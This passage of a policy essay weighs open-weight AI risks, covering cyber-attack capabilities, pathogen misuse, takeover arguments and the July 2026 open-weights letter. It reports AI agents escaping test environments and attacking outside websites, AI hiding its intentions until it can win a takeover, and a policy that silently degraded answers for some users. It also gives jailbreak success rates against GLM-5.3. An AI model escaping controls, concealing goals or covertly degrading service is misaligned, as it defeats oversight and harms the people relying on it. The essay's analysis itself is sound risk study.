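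GLM-5.3 is a bigger step. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in Anthropic's 29 September report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models were now available to everyone. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

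The report's best comparison of skill is a test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from public information about known flaws. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention. On a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully on only 4%, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't succeeded on any.

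Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but Fasano and colleagues could cite CAISI, which had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, show that the advantage of Anthropic's newer closed model, Mythos 5, over GLM-5.3 grows when an attacker has more time. With six hours to build attacks instead of two, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

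On 29 October, Epoch AI published its test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped. Anyone who can work out from a fix what was wrong can attack users who haven't updated yet. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build attacks for six Firefox releases, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Anthropic had found something similar with a closed model, Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and another eight from 21 Windows fixes. Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited this work.

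Each attacker needs to succeed only once, and a working attack can be copied, so the second attacker doesn't need a frontier model. All users of a program therefore depend on how fast updates arrive. A count of only those able to run GLM-5.3 would miss people who buy or steal what it produces.

### What defenders have done

Defenders have also had powerful models, and for longer. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open-weight models existed. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

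This came from a closed model, so it supports giving defenders a head start. At least one case points the other way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. In Cybernews's *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. If he is right, restrictions meant to keep capable models from criminals also kept them from a company under attack. His account is second-hand, however, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

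A programme like Glasswing can reach Mozilla, but it won't reach every hospital, school and town council that might soon need to defend itself. Open-weight models can reach any of these places that has someone able to use them.

It is also doubtful that better tools will be enough for defenders. The think tank BISI, in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expects attackers to have the near-term advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must secure whole systems. It also expects known but unfixed flaws to accumulate, because someone has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, and write and distribute the fix.

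In a September post called *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn wrote that "findings are getting very cheap; the fixes are not." Patching the Linux kernel does not protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012, and some critical machines can be updated only by someone who is physically present. By jyn's estimate, $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware is enough to run GLM-5.3-Flash at home around the clock. Another group had already posted a version with the refusals removed.

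Still, jyn opposed banning the weights from American and European websites, because people would share them elsewhere and another laboratory would release a model as good. In the same post, jyn opposed a blanket ban on access to the strongest closed models, because it would take away the defenders' best tools, and asked governments to fund repairs and set deadlines for them.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read this as an admission that nobody can keep strong offensive AI in benign hands any longer. If so, defenders should plan as though every serious attacker already has it, and they would gain little from knowing whether it has 5,000 holders or 20,000.

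### Can society wait for the first disaster?

Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last, thinks society can wait and see how dangerous they are. He argues in Astral Codex Ten, on political as well as technical grounds, that governments rarely do much to prepare for a disaster but react strongly after one. He concludes that people worried about AI should use their limited influence on dangers where waiting for the first incident would be too late.

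Alexander doesn't think hacking is one of those dangers. He expects that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage and some companies will face lawsuits, and that the public will then panic and governments will ban open weights. He doesn't find it plausible that governments would look on while the internet collapsed.

He is more worried about biological attacks but reaches the same view. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person will then kill two, which he thinks will be enough to prompt the ban. He admits that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might try between those two points. But he expects AI to make attacks more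 frequent as well as more deadly, and if it doesn't, he thinks the hacking will have alarmed people by then.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that the first disaster will be small. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Most people would never do it, but some would, and states lack the policing to stop every individual and the means to act together reliably. In that world, each additional person with the recipe adds to the risk.

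Whether AI help with pathogens would be like this depends on how many people would use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed this in comments under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, an essay about the scenario's neglect of open models. The comments appear to be his, since the essay thanks him for them by name. He doubted that many groups want to make a "super virus", but said he would be much more concerned if someone could show him ten that wanted to and lacked only the knowledge a language model could supply. If the chance were 1 in 100 for each group, ten such groups would give the combined chance of 9.6% in the earlier example.

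Existing copies are another problem for Alexander's plan. A ban passed after the first attack can stop new releases, but everyone keeps the models they already have. Publishers would continue releasing better models until the attack happened, investigators traced it to AI, and legislators passed the ban. The plan works only if the last model released before the ban is still harmless.

Closed models make this somewhat easier, because their abilities usually appear in open-weight models months later. If tests found that a closed model could help a novice make a pathogen, a government could act on that result without waiting for someone to die. Alexander doubts that any government would, and his account of hacking suggests why. He wrote in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. According to Anthropic, they had them by the end of September.

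### Takeover and the six-month lead

AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, is different because the danger doesn't require a malicious holder. Alexander doesn't want to wait for a first incident here. A system cleverer than people would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Even so, he thinks that open weights add little to this risk, for these reasons:

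1. Nobody knows how to align AI, that is, how to make sure it does what people intend. Open-weight hobbyists therefore can't spoil a solution that closed laboratories already have.
2. If those laboratories do find a solution, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones. That leaves six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy.
3. When dangerous open models do arrive, stronger, aligned closed models will be on the defenders' side.

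In Hirshleifer's terms, this is a best-shot argument. The strongest aligned system protects everyone, so the number of weaker, badly behaved ones matters little, and the number of holders would have almost no effect on the risk of takeover.

Six months is within the measured range of the lag, though that range starts at about three. The argument also assumes that defenders can use the time. In cybersecurity, they used their head start to repair thousands of flaws, but the Firefox test shows that attacks still succeed between a fix and its installation. With six months of warning about a danger, defenders would probably have a good list of what to repair well before they had made the repairs. An open model attempting a takeover would have to exploit some weakness, and many of the weaknesses it needed might still be unrepaired.

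In 2025, a critic made a related complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a race between one American and one Chinese company leads to superintelligence within a few years. The critic found one passing reference to "open source" and nothing about open models. In the scenario, a system in February 2028 offers a plan for releasing "mirror life", synthetic organisms that could destroy the biosphere. Assuming open models lag by a year, the critic asked why a system that terrifies its developers in February 2028 shouldn't terrify anyone in February 2029, when the public could download its equal.

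The essay gives three reasons for taking open models seriously even when they are behind the frontier. Their risks are harder to mitigate. The models also reach people with no stake in the existing order, as well as states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia, which may never train a frontier model but have plenty of military and hacking expertise to combine with one. And if the leading laboratories slow down to work on safety, the world spends longer without strong AI defenders while older capabilities spread.

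In replies that appear to be his, Kokotajlo accepts that some minor laboratory might release an equivalent of a 2027 model in 2028. But he argues that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably catch a terrorist group before it built a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they didn't. During such rapid progress, he writes, a one-year lag "means irrelevance". He says more than once that he isn't confident, and notes that space was short.

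The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, a lead of six months or a year over open-weight models is enormous, and the leader's defences could overwhelm anything built on those models. If progress is steady, the leader is only moderately stronger, and thousands of slightly weaker systems with careless owners are harder to dismiss as a risk. The reply about superintelligent defenders also assumes that the defenders are aligned, that they watch nearly everyone, and that people are content to live under that surveillance. It removes the danger from many holders by giving a few actors extraordinary power.

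Alexander's condition about alignment is the one most in doubt today. Ding and Anderson recounted that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment was milder. So far, the incidents that look most like loss of control have come from the pretraining developers with the strongest models. That fits Alexander's view and is a good reason to worry about those companies first. It doesn't show that open models are safe, because private holders have no duty to report a similar incident and might not notice one.

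For takeover, the fifth premise is probably false as long as a few closed laboratories lead by months and can control their own systems. It becomes more plausible as their lead shrinks or if they lose that control. For misuse, the premise is true in a limited sense, because one holder can be enough to cause harm, but only a small minority of holders add to the risk.

### The July letter and Amodei's answer

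The arguments above treat extra holders as harmless at best, but on 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a group of American companies and others argued that extra holders make AI safer. Their open letter, published in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, also counted 25. The number grew as more companies joined. PPC Land counted 77 in an account of the following Monday, and Microsoft's copy of the letter, also titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 as of 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

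Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own technology. On safety, it accepts that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, which is close to the fourth premise. But it argues against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and because many outside researchers can find and repair flaws that a closed company might miss. It also argues that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since those models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

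CrowdStrike signed on the first day. Three months later it reported the DeepSeek attacks, which is consistent with the letter's prediction that attackers will have advanced AI. The signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Fortune (2026) pointed out that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Many of the other signatories sell cloud computing or software that works with any model, so cheaper models would help them too.

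In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski accepts that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy, withdrawn after criticism, that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Konwinski objects more to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make this decision than to the decision itself. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and discover mistakes.

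The Anthropic episode illustrates correlated failure. When one company changes a closed model for everyone, its mistakes also reach everyone except users with a private copy of another model, so central correction works only if the company is right.

Anthropic didn't sign. The Next Web quoted a critic who said the reason was that open weights compete with the company's economic strategy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement the company published on 27 July. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that legitimate businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

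Amodei has two main fears, which correspond closely to Hirshleifer's extremes. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Only the strongest model matters for that, so he considers it irrelevant whether the weights are public. A model trained in secret for an army might be the most dangerous of all. His other fear is misuse or misalignment of capable models, and there he thinks open weights potentially pose a higher risk because they are very hard to guard or monitor and cannot be withdrawn.

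He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, but rejected its confidence that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme.

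A software maker can sometimes send out a fix within days, but there is no comparable way to make people immune to a pathogen. The letter could therefore be right about cybersecurity and Amodei right about biology. Nearly all the recorded cases in this section concern cybersecurity, and they don't settle the question even there.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for smaller models from start-ups and universities. He would also restrict chip sales to China and crack down on large-scale distillation. He said testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, and that nobody should assume the answer in advance. But his colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews. Amodei accepts that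 testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks that is possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

The strength of the letter's argument about concentration depends on the number of holders. Small holders run so little of the world's AI that thousands of them barely change the effective number of actors. They can still restrain the big companies, because customers who can switch have bargaining power. Cybernews reports that Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when its engineers moved from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. But that benefit doesn't require everyone to have the weights, since a few dozen independent hosts might provide most of it.

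If each actor independently has the 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster assumed earlier, the risk of at least one disaster is 0.5% with 50 actors, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. Going from five actors to 50 makes power much less concentrated and adds less than half a percentage point of risk, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces concentration very little further and adds over 50 points. If these made-up numbers are anywhere near right, the best number of holders for a dangerous model is more than five and far fewer than 10,000.

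Konwinski, who rejects "openness at all costs," makes a proposal of this kind. He wants a publicly supported research commons where scientists from many institutions can work with frontier models. It would let far more people check the companies' work without giving copies to anonymous holders. But someone would still have to decide who gets access, and the letter's signatories don't want anyone to have that power. Alexander has doubts about how long open weights can last, but he sees the signatories' point. He thinks that without open weights there are fewer and harder ways to stay independent of the AI companies, and that defenders of open weights deserve the chance to try.
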